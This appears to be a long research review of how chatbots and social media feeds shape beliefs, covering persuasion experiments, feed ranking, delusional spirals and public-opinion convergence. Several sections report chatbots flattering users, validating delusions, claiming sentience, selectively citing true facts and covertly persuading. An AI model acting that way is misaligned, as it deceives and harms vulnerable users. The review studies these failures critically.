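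Sorting can also distort people's sense of what is normal. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people. Ranking by engagement filled simulated feeds with moral, emotional posts that favored the reader's own side. Readers then overestimated how common such posts were, which partly explained why they intended to write more of them. A bridging algorithm showed fewer of these posts but made people underestimate how common some of them were.

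### AI inside the feed

Platforms are blurring the line between feeds and chatbots by adding AI to discussions. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, tested AI-written summaries in simulated social media. People who saw the summaries wrote better comments but engaged less with the threads, and toxicity didn't rise systematically. Their comments also resembled the summaries more closely. Summaries may therefore improve a discussion while steering everyone towards the same few arguments, but better comments don't show that anyone's beliefs changed.

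In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), 63% of people who posted in human-only discussions received no reply, compared with 27% when generic AI participants joined and 21% when the AI participants had personas. But people replied to one another less often when the generic AI was present, with 0.35 replies per person, down from 0.48 in human-only discussions. This drop did not occur when the AI participants had personas.

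### Who controls each feature?

Users can ask a chatbot for counterarguments, more detail or a debate, though in these experiments the researchers made most of those choices. Companies write a chatbot's hidden instructions and choose how a feed ranks posts. Training determines how the chatbot behaves by default. In the table, "towards the chatbot's side" means that a feature loosens beliefs the chatbot argues against and hardens those it argues for.

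| Feature | Medium | Who controls it | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the user's belief | Chatbot | User, company | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Loosens |
| More facts and detail | Chatbot | User, company, training | Position and belief strength | Towards the chatbot's side |
| Training to persuade | Chatbot | Training | Position | Towards the chatbot's side |
| Extra personal information | Chatbot | User, company | Position | Slightly further towards the chatbot's side |
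| Neutral instead of hedged tone | Chatbot | User, company, training | Position and belief strength | Towards the chatbot's side |
| Receptive disagreement with questions, instead of blunt disagreement | Chatbot | User, company, training | Extremity; warmth towards opponents | No difference in extremity; warmer, and people are more willing to return |
| Ally who disagrees | Chatbot | Company | Affective polarization | Falls briefly; **lower satisfaction** |
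| Opponent who agrees | Chatbot | Company | Affective polarization | Falls briefly; **lower satisfaction** |
| Defending one's own view instead of playing devil's advocate | Chatbot | User, company | Position; feelings about opponents | Loosens more; hostility falls more |
| Ranking by approval from the user's own side | Feed | Company | Spread and accuracy of beliefs | More polarized and less accurate, but users find the posts insightful |
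| Ranking by approval from both sides | Feed | Company | Spread of beliefs | More consensus on some topics |
| Ranking by what the user's own side overlooks | Feed | Company | Accuracy of forecasts | More accurate on some topics |
| AI summaries of discussions | Feed | Company | Quality and variety of comments | Better but more alike; **lower engagement** |

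## Can repeated chatbot use trap some people in a false belief?

Repeated chatbot use seems to have drawn some people deeper into false beliefs, but nobody knows how often this happens or how many of them would have become deluded anyway. Most experiments with chatbots can't answer these questions, because they last a few minutes and report averages. If one person in 1,000 became 90 points surer of something false and the other 999 did not change, the average would rise by only 0.09 points.

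The extreme cases involve delusions, which psychiatrists define as beliefs that do not change despite conflicting evidence. Delusions are a common symptom of psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality. Journalists often write about "AI psychosis", but *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, points out that this is not an established diagnosis.

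### How agreement adds up

Suppose a man is 60% sure that he has found a flaw in a famous theory, so his odds are 1.5 to 1. He asks a chatbot, and it confirms his idea. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief,

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if he is right / chance of this reply if he is wrong)

He assumes that the chatbot would confirm a correct idea 80% of the time and a mistaken one 40% of the time, so each confirming reply is worth 2 to 1. After four of them, his odds are

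1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 to 1

and he is 96% sure. But if the chatbot would have confirmed his idea either way, the replies were worth nothing, and he should still be at 60%.

If a chatbot agrees with him automatically in only half of its replies and answers honestly in the rest, it confirms a correct idea 90% of the time and a mistaken one 70% of the time. Each confirmation then favors the idea being correct by 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29 to 1.

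| Replies that agree automatically | Worth of each confirmation | Justified belief after four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 1 | 96% |
| Half | 1.29 to 1 | 80% |
| All | 1 to 1 | 60% |

The man is wrong only about how readily the chatbot agrees. If a chatbot that sometimes flatters disagrees with him, that is still good evidence against his idea. In both of the first two rows, a reply rejecting his idea would count 3 to 1 against it.

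### A model of the spiral

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) adds a feedback loop to this arithmetic. The more certain the simulated user becomes of a claim, the more often she states it, which gives the chatbot more chances to confirm it.

The user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model they are safe, but she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

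1. She states an opinion at random, in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial reply picks a fact at random, while a sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports her stated opinion, even if the claim is false.
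4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each misleading reply multiplies the user's odds on the false answer by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and each accurate reply divides them by the same amount. Chandra and colleagues call a spiral "catastrophic" when the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. From even odds, this takes 12 more misleading replies than accurate ones, because 99% certainty requires odds of 99 to 1, and 1.5¹¹ ≈ 86 is too low but 1.5¹² ≈ 130 is enough.

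The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare when the chatbot was always impartial, but happened in half of the conversations when it was always sycophantic. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. The researchers cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50–70% of the time.

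The simulated chatbot confirms whatever the user has just said, without trying to convince her of anything in particular, so a chance early lean in one direction can grow into certainty. A chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of her opinion, caused fewer of these spirals.

### Why true facts and warnings are not enough

In the simulations, stopping the chatbot from inventing things made spirals rarer but did not eliminate them, because a chatbot can still mention true facts selectively.

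The model's own numbers show how this works. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot can support her truthfully whenever at least one of its two facts points that way, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6² = 64%. If she says that they are safe, it misleads her only when both facts point the wrong way, which has a probability of 0.4² = 16%. With a chatbot that always flatters but never lies, the chance of a misleading reply is therefore

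0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*)

where *p* is her belief that vaccines are dangerous. At the start, *p* is 0.5 and the chance is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But it passes 50% once *p* rises above about 71%. Three more misleading replies than accurate ones would take her from 50% to 77%, and from there the next reply is more likely to push her further from the truth than to bring her back.

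Another remedy is to warn people about sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter her and estimates how often it does so during the conversation. Spirals became much rarer, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above that level they became less common, because constant flattery is easy to detect. The informed user was more vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true facts than to one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

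Something similar has happened to real people. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chat transcripts show that both men eventually suspected their chatbots of flattering them, but their beliefs kept growing.

The researchers present their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot, but this limit applies only to people who rely on the chatbot alone. The simulated user never asks a doctor, reads a newspaper or stops using the chatbot. The experiment with 30 decisions also found that ordinary chatbots often mention drawbacks people had not considered, which would slow the loop. The model shows that careful reasoning does not guarantee safety, but it can't show how many people spiral.

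### What doctors have seen

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had psychosis. Short of sleep after a period on call, she asked GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced during another sleepless night, it told her, "You're not crazy." Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with her brother.

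She recovered with antipsychotic medication. The delusion returned three months later, after she had stopped taking the medication and lost sleep again while traveling. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the second episode arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

Pierre and colleagues conclude from the chat logs that the chatbot clearly helped her first delusions to form. But the relapse suggests that she could become deluded without much help. She also had other risk factors, including a mood disorder, prescribed stimulants and a lifelong tendency towards magical thinking. Nobody can know what she would have believed after those sleepless nights if she had not used a chatbot.

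A chatbot can also do harm by reinforcing a delusion it did not start. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania came from drug use. His chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted the medical advice he had received.

Case reports describe patients whom doctors found striking, so they are of little use for estimating how common such cases are. For a more systematic look, Danish researchers screened the health records of nearly 54,000 people with mental illness. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, they found several patients whom chatbot use seemed to have harmed, mainly by worsening their delusions. In Neuroscience News, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, says there are probably many more cases missing from the records. The researchers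 also found patients who used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms. They stress that the study does not show that chatbot use directly caused the harm.

### Inside the conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages exchanged between chatbots and 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of these people came from a support group called the Human Line Project. A language model labeled each message, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels.

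Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. In 21.2% of chatbot messages, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, and in 37.5% it attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. More than 70% of chatbot messages counted as sycophantic in some way, but that category includes simply summarizing what the user has said.

Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. Expressions of romantic interest may keep people talking, or people already attached to a chatbot may both talk longer and express romantic interest more often.

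*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examined who was influencing whom in what appear to be the same 19 people's logs. It estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of further delusional messages from the user and the chatbot, and how quickly that influence faded.

| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until half has faded | Average over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
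| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths are in log-odds, so an average of 0.38 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by *e*^0.38, or about 1.5, and an average of 1.09 multiplies them by about 3. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. On average, the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to stay consistent with what it had written.

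A chatbot's earlier replies may help keep a delusion going, in addition to the flattery that is usually blamed. If so, starting a new conversation might help, unless the chatbot's memory carries the delusion over. Mehta and colleagues did not test whether starting a new conversation helps.

A model that included the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the logs much better than one without it. This is evidence of a feedback loop, but not proof, because something outside the conversation could affect both the user's messages and the chatbot's. For example, a user might write more delusional messages for hours during a sleepless night, and the chatbot's replies would seem to predict them. The labels were also imperfect, since a majority of human raters would have disagreed with about a third of the "delusional" labels that the language model gave to user messages.

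A larger set of reports comes from a form on the Human Line Project's website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 of these accounts, about half from the people affected and half from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and 50 of those also described a chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Chatbots may have done the same in the other 52, since people could leave out anything they were not asked about. Nearly half of the 102 involved a belief that the AI was conscious, but the form for relatives and friends asked about this directly, which probably raised the number.

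Most of the reported harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that ChatGPT's sycophantic update and a new memory feature both arrived that April. The timing is only weak evidence that these changes caused harm, because more people were using chatbots and the form opened only in August 2025, so recent cases were more likely to be reported.

*DelusionEval* (2026) tested how newer chatbots would continue 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals. The chatbots still showed behaviors typical of such spirals. In a study described by The Washington Times (2026), psychiatrists gave ChatGPT 79 statements that someone with psychosis might make and 79 ordinary ones for comparison. All the versions they tested often responded inappropriately to the first kind, and the free version did worst. Neither study measured how the chatbots' responses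 affected users' beliefs.

### How common is it?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The Collective Intelligence Project calculates that this was about 560,000 people at the time.

The estimate depends on software that detects rare events, and OpenAI warns that such software produces false positives. Suppose that 0.05% of users really show these signs and the software catches 80% of them, or 0.04% of all users. If it also wrongly flags just 3 in every 10,000 of the others, the total is

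0.04% + 0.03% = 0.07%

and more than 40% of the people it flags are false positives. It would also miss some real cases, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 0.07%.

Even a perfect count would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed. Any large population includes some people with psychosis, and those who use ChatGPT may write about their delusions there, as they might in emails or a diary. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how common these signs are among similar people who don't use chatbots.

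In the Global Dialogues survey, more people said that AI made them surer than said that social media did. The survey also measured delusional thinking with a standard questionnaire. People who scored higher were more likely to seek validation from AI for beliefs that people around them had dismissed (*r* = 0.37). This correlation is moderate, with differences in one measure accounting for about 14% of the differences in the other. Chatbots may encourage delusional thinking, people prone to such thinking may turn to chatbots for agreement, or both may be true.

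Higher scorers were also more likely to feel patronized (*r* = 0.39) and to be suspicious of the AI's unwavering support (*r* = 0.365). They resemble the informed user in the simulations, who suspects flattery but can still spiral into a false belief.

### Studies with comparison groups

For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 and screened them for early symptoms of psychosis. Those who had used generative AI scored 13.9 on average, and those who never had scored 13.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If simply using chatbots often caused such symptoms, users should have scored noticeably higher. But only 106 people had never used AI, and a survey of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

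The differences appeared among users. The table compares those whose scores suggested an elevated risk of psychosis with the rest.

| | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| See AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| Agree that AI can reveal they are special, unique or powerful | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| Agree that they have discovered hidden truths through AI | 17.8% | 3.6% |

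Heavy use could worsen symptoms, symptoms could lead to heavy use, or loneliness could increase both. Buck and Maheux surveyed each person only once, so they can't separate these explanations. Some of the overlap also comes from the questions themselves, since someone who generally feels singled out for secret messages is likely to say the same about AI.

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* identified 73 patients with psychosis whose records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center mentioned AI. Raters judged that 28 had AI psychosis and that 17 had used AI without any apparent effect on their illness. The other 28 had delusions about AI, but their records contained no evidence that they had talked to an AI.

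About 61% of the patients with AI psychosis were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than in the other two groups. Early in the illness, people may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot agreeing with them. In 18 of the 28 cases, the raters judged that AI had mainly amplified an existing problem. But everyone in the study had psychosis, so the study can't show whether talking to a chatbot makes psychosis more likely.

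People can build delusions around any familiar technology, as with the patients whose delusions were about an AI they had apparently never talked to. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* notes that patients in earlier decades believed that radio, television or online platforms were sending them personal messages. A chatbot differs from these because it really does reply to the patient.

In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, who helped write the report on the woman who lost her brother, calls cause and effect between chatbot use and delusions a "chicken and egg" problem. Deliberately provoking delusions to settle the question would be unethical, but researchers could randomly assign vulnerable users either an ordinary chatbot or one designed to question such beliefs, then follow both groups for several months.

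### YouTube's rabbit holes

People had a similar fear about feeds before chatbots became popular. According to the "rabbit hole" theory, YouTube's recommendations lead ordinary viewers step by step towards extreme videos. Testing this theory requires data on real viewers, not just audits with automated accounts.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) combined survey answers from 1,181 Americans with records of what they watched. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other websites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for those channels.

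This counts against the idea that YouTube commonly turns ordinary viewers into extremists, but the videos could still have hardened the views of people who went looking for them. The records date from 2020, after YouTube changed its recommendations to show less borderline material, so earlier viewers may have had a different experience.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues could see that viewing of extreme content was concentrated in a small group because they also had records from people who watched none. Chatbot research still lacks an equivalent study, and the logs of delusional spirals come only from people who reported harm. Severe cases may also turn out to be concentrated among people who were already vulnerable, but that would not make chatbots harmless to them.

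Chatbots and feeds would also trap people in different ways. A feed supplies a community and an endless stream of other people's claims. A believer can find allies, borrow their arguments and gain status by repeating them, so giving up the belief may mean losing friends. But the videos and posts are not about that particular person, and strangers may object.

A chatbot can help a user develop an idea in private. It can turn a vague suspicion about physics into pages of equations within minutes, without anyone else having to find the idea plausible. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media contained coded messages guiding him on a "mission". After starting treatment, he went from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot, and his parents noticed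 that he was becoming more secretive. Unlike the online media he had been interpreting, the chatbot could discuss his interpretations with him.

A belief someone develops alone with a chatbot has no community to defend it, so a friend or relative might find it easier to challenge, but only if they hear about it. In the Global Dialogues survey, people with higher scores for delusional thinking were more likely to hide how much they used AI from their families and therapists (*r* = 0.42).

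## Does everyday chatbot use draw public opinion together?

Everyday chatbot use may draw public opinion together slightly, but nobody has observed this yet. Several writers predicted it in early 2026, reasoning that people of all political views question the same few models. Even a tiny effect on each person could matter because the prediction applies to all users, whereas delusional spirals may affect only a small share of them.

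### The argument

In *Pro-social media*, Matthews calls a medium "diverging" if it pushes people's views of reality apart and "converging" if it brings them closer together. The printing press was diverging, because it let Protestants spread their ideas widely and let scholars compare texts that contradicted one another. American television news was converging from the 1950s to the 1990s, when three networks gave most of the country a similar picture of events. Matthews thinks social media is diverging and chatbots are converging.

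One of Matthews's examples comes from X, where users asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, about a video of an immigration agent killing a driver in Minneapolis. Some asked whether the driver had tried to run the agent over. Grok said she had not, which displeased many conservatives in the thread. Matthews reports that rival models gave similar answers.

The philosopher Dan Williams developed the idea in a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes its central claim, that language models are "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts. Later that month John Burn-Murdoch made a similar case in the Financial Times, in a column excerpted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

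1. Different models give similar answers, which lean towards expert opinion.
2. Competition will keep them that way, because companies profit from accuracy.
3. People ask chatbots about the world and take the answers seriously.
4. People who start with different views therefore move towards the same ones.

Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) also contrasts the incentives of AI companies with those of social media companies. Kotran's *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (2026) explains that the AI companies' incentive comes from their most important customers, which are businesses. A lawyer or banker has little use for a model that gets facts wrong.

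### Do different models give similar answers?

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test of six models on 107 issues from Sweden's 2026 election. The researchers gave the models 77 kinds of writing task, such as analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, and collected about 148,000 texts. They classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal it discussed, then compared the results with the parties' positions. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral and GPT usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender.

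This complicates Matthews's use of Grok as an example. Grok may agree with other models about what a video shows but disagree about how many immigrants a country should admit. The case for convergence is therefore stronger for facts than for values.

Chatbots can give similar answers that don't reflect expert opinion. According to Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), two news researchers writing in Politico found that leading chatbots cite partisan websites as if they were neutral news.

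### The Financial Times simulation

Burn-Murdoch tested the argument with simulated users. The evidence in the column drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, and UnHerd (2026) describes the method in a critique by the organizational scientist James Rosen-Birch. Language models played the users. Burn-Murdoch told half of them what to believe, based on survey data, and left the other half without instructions. They then discussed political subjects with each of the main chatbots. To estimate where a user would end up, Burn-Murdoch took a weighted average:

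new position = 0.8 × user's first position + 0.2 × position in the chatbot's reply

Burn-Murdoch concluded that chatbots nudge people away from the extremes. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek came out as center-left, and Grok as center-right. MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* attributes the pull toward the center partly to the models' training.

Rosen-Birch objects that the simulation never observed a person changing their mind. This is correct, and the formula shows why it matters. For any two users,

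new gap = 0.8 × gap between the users + 0.2 × gap between the replies

The table applies this to two people who start at 10 and 90, where 0 is the far left and 100 the far right.

| What the chatbots do | Replies | New positions | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give both people a centrist answer | 50 and 50 | 18 and 82 | 64 |
| Give both people a right-wing answer | 80 and 80 | 24 and 88 | 64 |
| Lean mildly towards each person's side | 40 and 65 | 16 and 85 | 69 |
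| Agree exactly with each person | 10 and 90 | 10 and 90 | 80 |
| Go further than each person | 0 and 100 | 8 and 92 | 84 |

The gap narrows whenever the replies are closer together than the people are. The simulation can therefore show that chatbots say similar things to people who disagree, but the formula assumes that people's views will move toward the replies. Convergence is also different from moderation. In the second row, the gap closes by the same amount as in the first, but this is because the left-wing person moves a long way while the right-wing person hardly moves.

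One of Rosen-Birch's weaker objections is that a language model's response to persuasion is a poor guide to a person's. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) supports the general worry, reporting five systematic distortions in models that imitate particular people. But by Rosen-Birch's own account, the formula determined how far each simulated user moved, so it didn't matter how easily they were convinced.

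Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy. But if the chatbots had flattered the simulated users, their replies to the left and the right would have been further apart, and the estimated convergence would have been smaller. The design could still miss flattery that builds up over weeks, and it cannot represent someone who stays at 90 but becomes surer of that position.

### Is a 20% shift realistic?

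Burn-Murdoch justified the 20% weight with a study of AI persuasion that, from Rosen-Birch's description, appears to be the one by Hackenburg and colleagues. In their average condition, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's assigned position. Someone who starts at 50 and hears a case for 100 has 50 points to travel, so a shift of that size would cover

9.4 / 50 ≈ 19%

of the distance. The weight is therefore reasonable for a chatbot that is trying to persuade someone who has agreed to listen. But Rosen-Birch is right that this is the wrong situation. Ordinary chatbots don't usually set out to change anyone's politics, and less than half of the effect in the study was still there a month later.

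Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something much closer to everyday use. For eight weeks, 3,160 people had access to a chatbot. A randomly chosen group got one that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others got an ordinary chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

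| Treatment | Change in attitude | Equivalent on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |

The quiet version had less than a tenth of the effect of the open one. If 20% is about right for open persuasion, the weight for quiet persuasion would be very roughly

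20% × (0.034 / 0.36) ≈ 1.9%

With that weight, if both people got a centrist answer, the gap between 10 and 90 would shrink from 80 points to about 78.5, not to 64.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of AI, since chatbots cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation. For the same reason, there is less reason to hope that they will bring people together. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that the strong persuasion seen in studies occurs outside them.

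The experiment doesn't rule out convergence, though. It covered one policy, which may rarely have come up, whereas a person who uses chatbots for ten years will ask about hundreds of subjects. Small shifts could add up over that time, or each could fade before the next.

### What do people actually ask?

Many people now look things up with chatbots, but few of their conversations are about politics. Kotran cites 2026 Pew Research Center surveys in which half of American adults had used a chatbot and a quarter used one daily. The most common purpose was searching for information, which 42% of adults reported.

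*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 British adults taken just after the 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked them about politics or current affairs in the run-up to the vote, which the researchers estimate to be 13% of eligible voters. But when asked where they had got political information over the previous four weeks, only 9% of respondents named chatbots, compared with 36% for social media and 54% for television. The figures for chatbots are probably higher now, since far more people use them than in 2024.

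Zu classed only 3.9% of conversations as political, and even fewer offered an opportunity to change someone's politics, because that figure includes requests to explain a benefit or draft a complaint to a government agency. A chatbot helping someone fill in an immigration form has no particular reason to discuss how many immigrants there should be.

Zu also compared Americans' messages just before and just after the Associated Press called the US presidential election for Donald Trump on November 6, 2024, using messages from other countries as a check. Only one of the three datasets, with about 3.2 million conversations, recorded both the times and locations needed for this. Americans did not bring up politics much more often after the call, but when they did, they were more likely to state an opinion, used more emotional language and took more extreme positions. There was no comparable change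 among users in other countries.

This doesn't show that chatbots made anyone more extreme. People with strong views may have had more to say that week, and Zu classified only what users wrote, not the replies. But people do bring their opinions to chatbots when feelings are strong, which gives a chatbot more extreme views to reinforce if it flatters them, or to correct if it offers evidence.

People who avoid political news probably won't ask chatbots for it either. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and AI will reinforce their habits more often than it transforms their understanding of politics.

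### Chatbots against web search

The same British team ran the best test of everyday political fact-finding. Luettgau and colleagues asked 1,147 people to rate true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated all the statements again.

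Doing research made people believe true statements more and false ones less. In the statistical model, this improvement was 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of search changed it by only 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). People who used chatbots also finished slightly faster, in an average of 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8 for those who used search.

The researchers treat the two methods as equally good, which goes a little beyond the data. The top of the interval is half as large as the improvement, so chatbots could have had a sizable advantage. To show that two methods are equivalent, the interval normally has to fit inside the range of differences defined in advance as negligible. Here, as the researchers note, the interval contains that whole range.

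After researching the four topics, people also agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones. The shift was about the same size whether they used a chatbot or online search, so the left-leaning nudge in the Financial Times simulation may have little to do with chatbots in particular.

A second trial, with 1,711 people, compared the standard GPT-4o with versions instructed to be sycophantic or persuasive. The instructions had no detectable effect on people's beliefs. People in this trial were researching factual claims instead of defending their opinions, which may be why the result differs from that of the experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme.

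The trials can't show whether chatbots harden beliefs, because their measure of extremism counted only people who crossed the middle of a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who went from 5 to 7 was not counted. The researchers also put the middle at 3.5 instead of the true midpoint, 4, so a change from 3 to 4 would count as switching sides.

Whether chatbots draw opinion together depends largely on what they replace. People who ask a chatbot instead of scrolling through a feed may swap provocative posts for something more like an encyclopedia, but the British results suggest that little will change if people use chatbots in place of web search. The Pew figures suggest that this second kind of replacement is common, since Americans use chatbots mainly to search for information. No study has yet measured how much time chatbots take away from feeds.

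How people phrase their questions matters too. In 2024, Sharma, Liao and Xiao reported in *Generative Echo Chamber?* that people asked more one-sided questions of a conversational search system than of an ordinary search engine, and that a system which shared their opinion made this worse. The models they tested are long out of date, but asking one-sided questions is a habit of users, so better models won't necessarily change it. Two people who ask "Why does rent control fail?" and "Why does rent control work?" can both get accurate answers and still end up with opinions that are further apart.

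### Partisan models, memory and advertising

Opinions could also fail to converge if people choose chatbots that share their politics, with conservatives asking a right-wing一one and liberals a left-wing one. Another essay in UnHerd argues that openly partisan models don't work well. When Elon Musk tried to make Grok "anti-woke", it began to imitate far-right accounts, and Musk abandoned the attempt. Since then, according to the essay, Grok has behaved much more like its rivals, with a subtler tilt to the right.

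The Swedish results suggest that the tilt is not always subtle. But partisan chatbots need not drive people apart. In the third row of the table above, each person consults a chatbot that leans their way, and the gap still narrows from 80 to 69, because both chatbots are more moderate than the people asking. The gap grows only if the chatbots are further apart than their users. Building such chatbots is technically easy. In the Swedish study, the models largely followed instructions to argue for or against a proposal, and in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, models told to promote conspiracy theories usually did so effectively. A lack of demand probably limits such chatbots for now, though that could change.

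Memory is a more immediate problem for Matthews's argument, which depends on models behaving in much the same way for everyone until a user gives them context. Many chatbots now carry context from one conversation to the next. Matthews calls sycophancy the biggest reason for doubt, but suspects that it becomes dangerous only for a minority of users who have supplied a lot of context. The Swedish test did not measure the effect of memory, since every task started without a history. The team plans to study what happens when a chatbot has information about the user. Other researchers have already found that a stored profile can make models agree with people more.

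Advertising could weaken the incentive to make chatbots accurate. According to Brady and Finkel's *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, OpenAI began showing ads to free users of ChatGPT in February 2026, and within six weeks annualized ad revenue exceeded $100 million. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel argue that even if nobody alters an answer for an advertiser, a company that earns more when people stay longer will gradually favor whatever keeps them there, and contradicting users seldom does. They think Facebook became polarizing in this way, without anyone intending it.

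The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it in chatbots is thin so far. Brady and Finkel also claim that the encouraging results come from chatbots designed to challenge people. This is true of the debunking experiments, but in the study of 30 decisions, an ordinary, fairly flattering chatbot also made people's choices more moderate. AI companies still have business customers, such as lawyers, who pay for accuracy. This may benefit everyone else if they use the same models, but it may not if companies train separate models for free users.

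### Could agreement harden official opinion?

Even if chatbots bring people's views together, as optimists expect, the shared view could be wrong, and people could hold it more firmly because everyone around them has heard the same thing. Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, warns of a new kind of groupthink.

Chatbots also seem to favor existing policies. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo. In one of the study's dilemmas, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. But when the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

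The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, with each policy presented once as new and once as existing. This made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. On average, the chatbots supported the policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% of the time when it was new. The odds of support were

(0.70 / 0.30) / (0.34 / 0.66) ≈ 4.5

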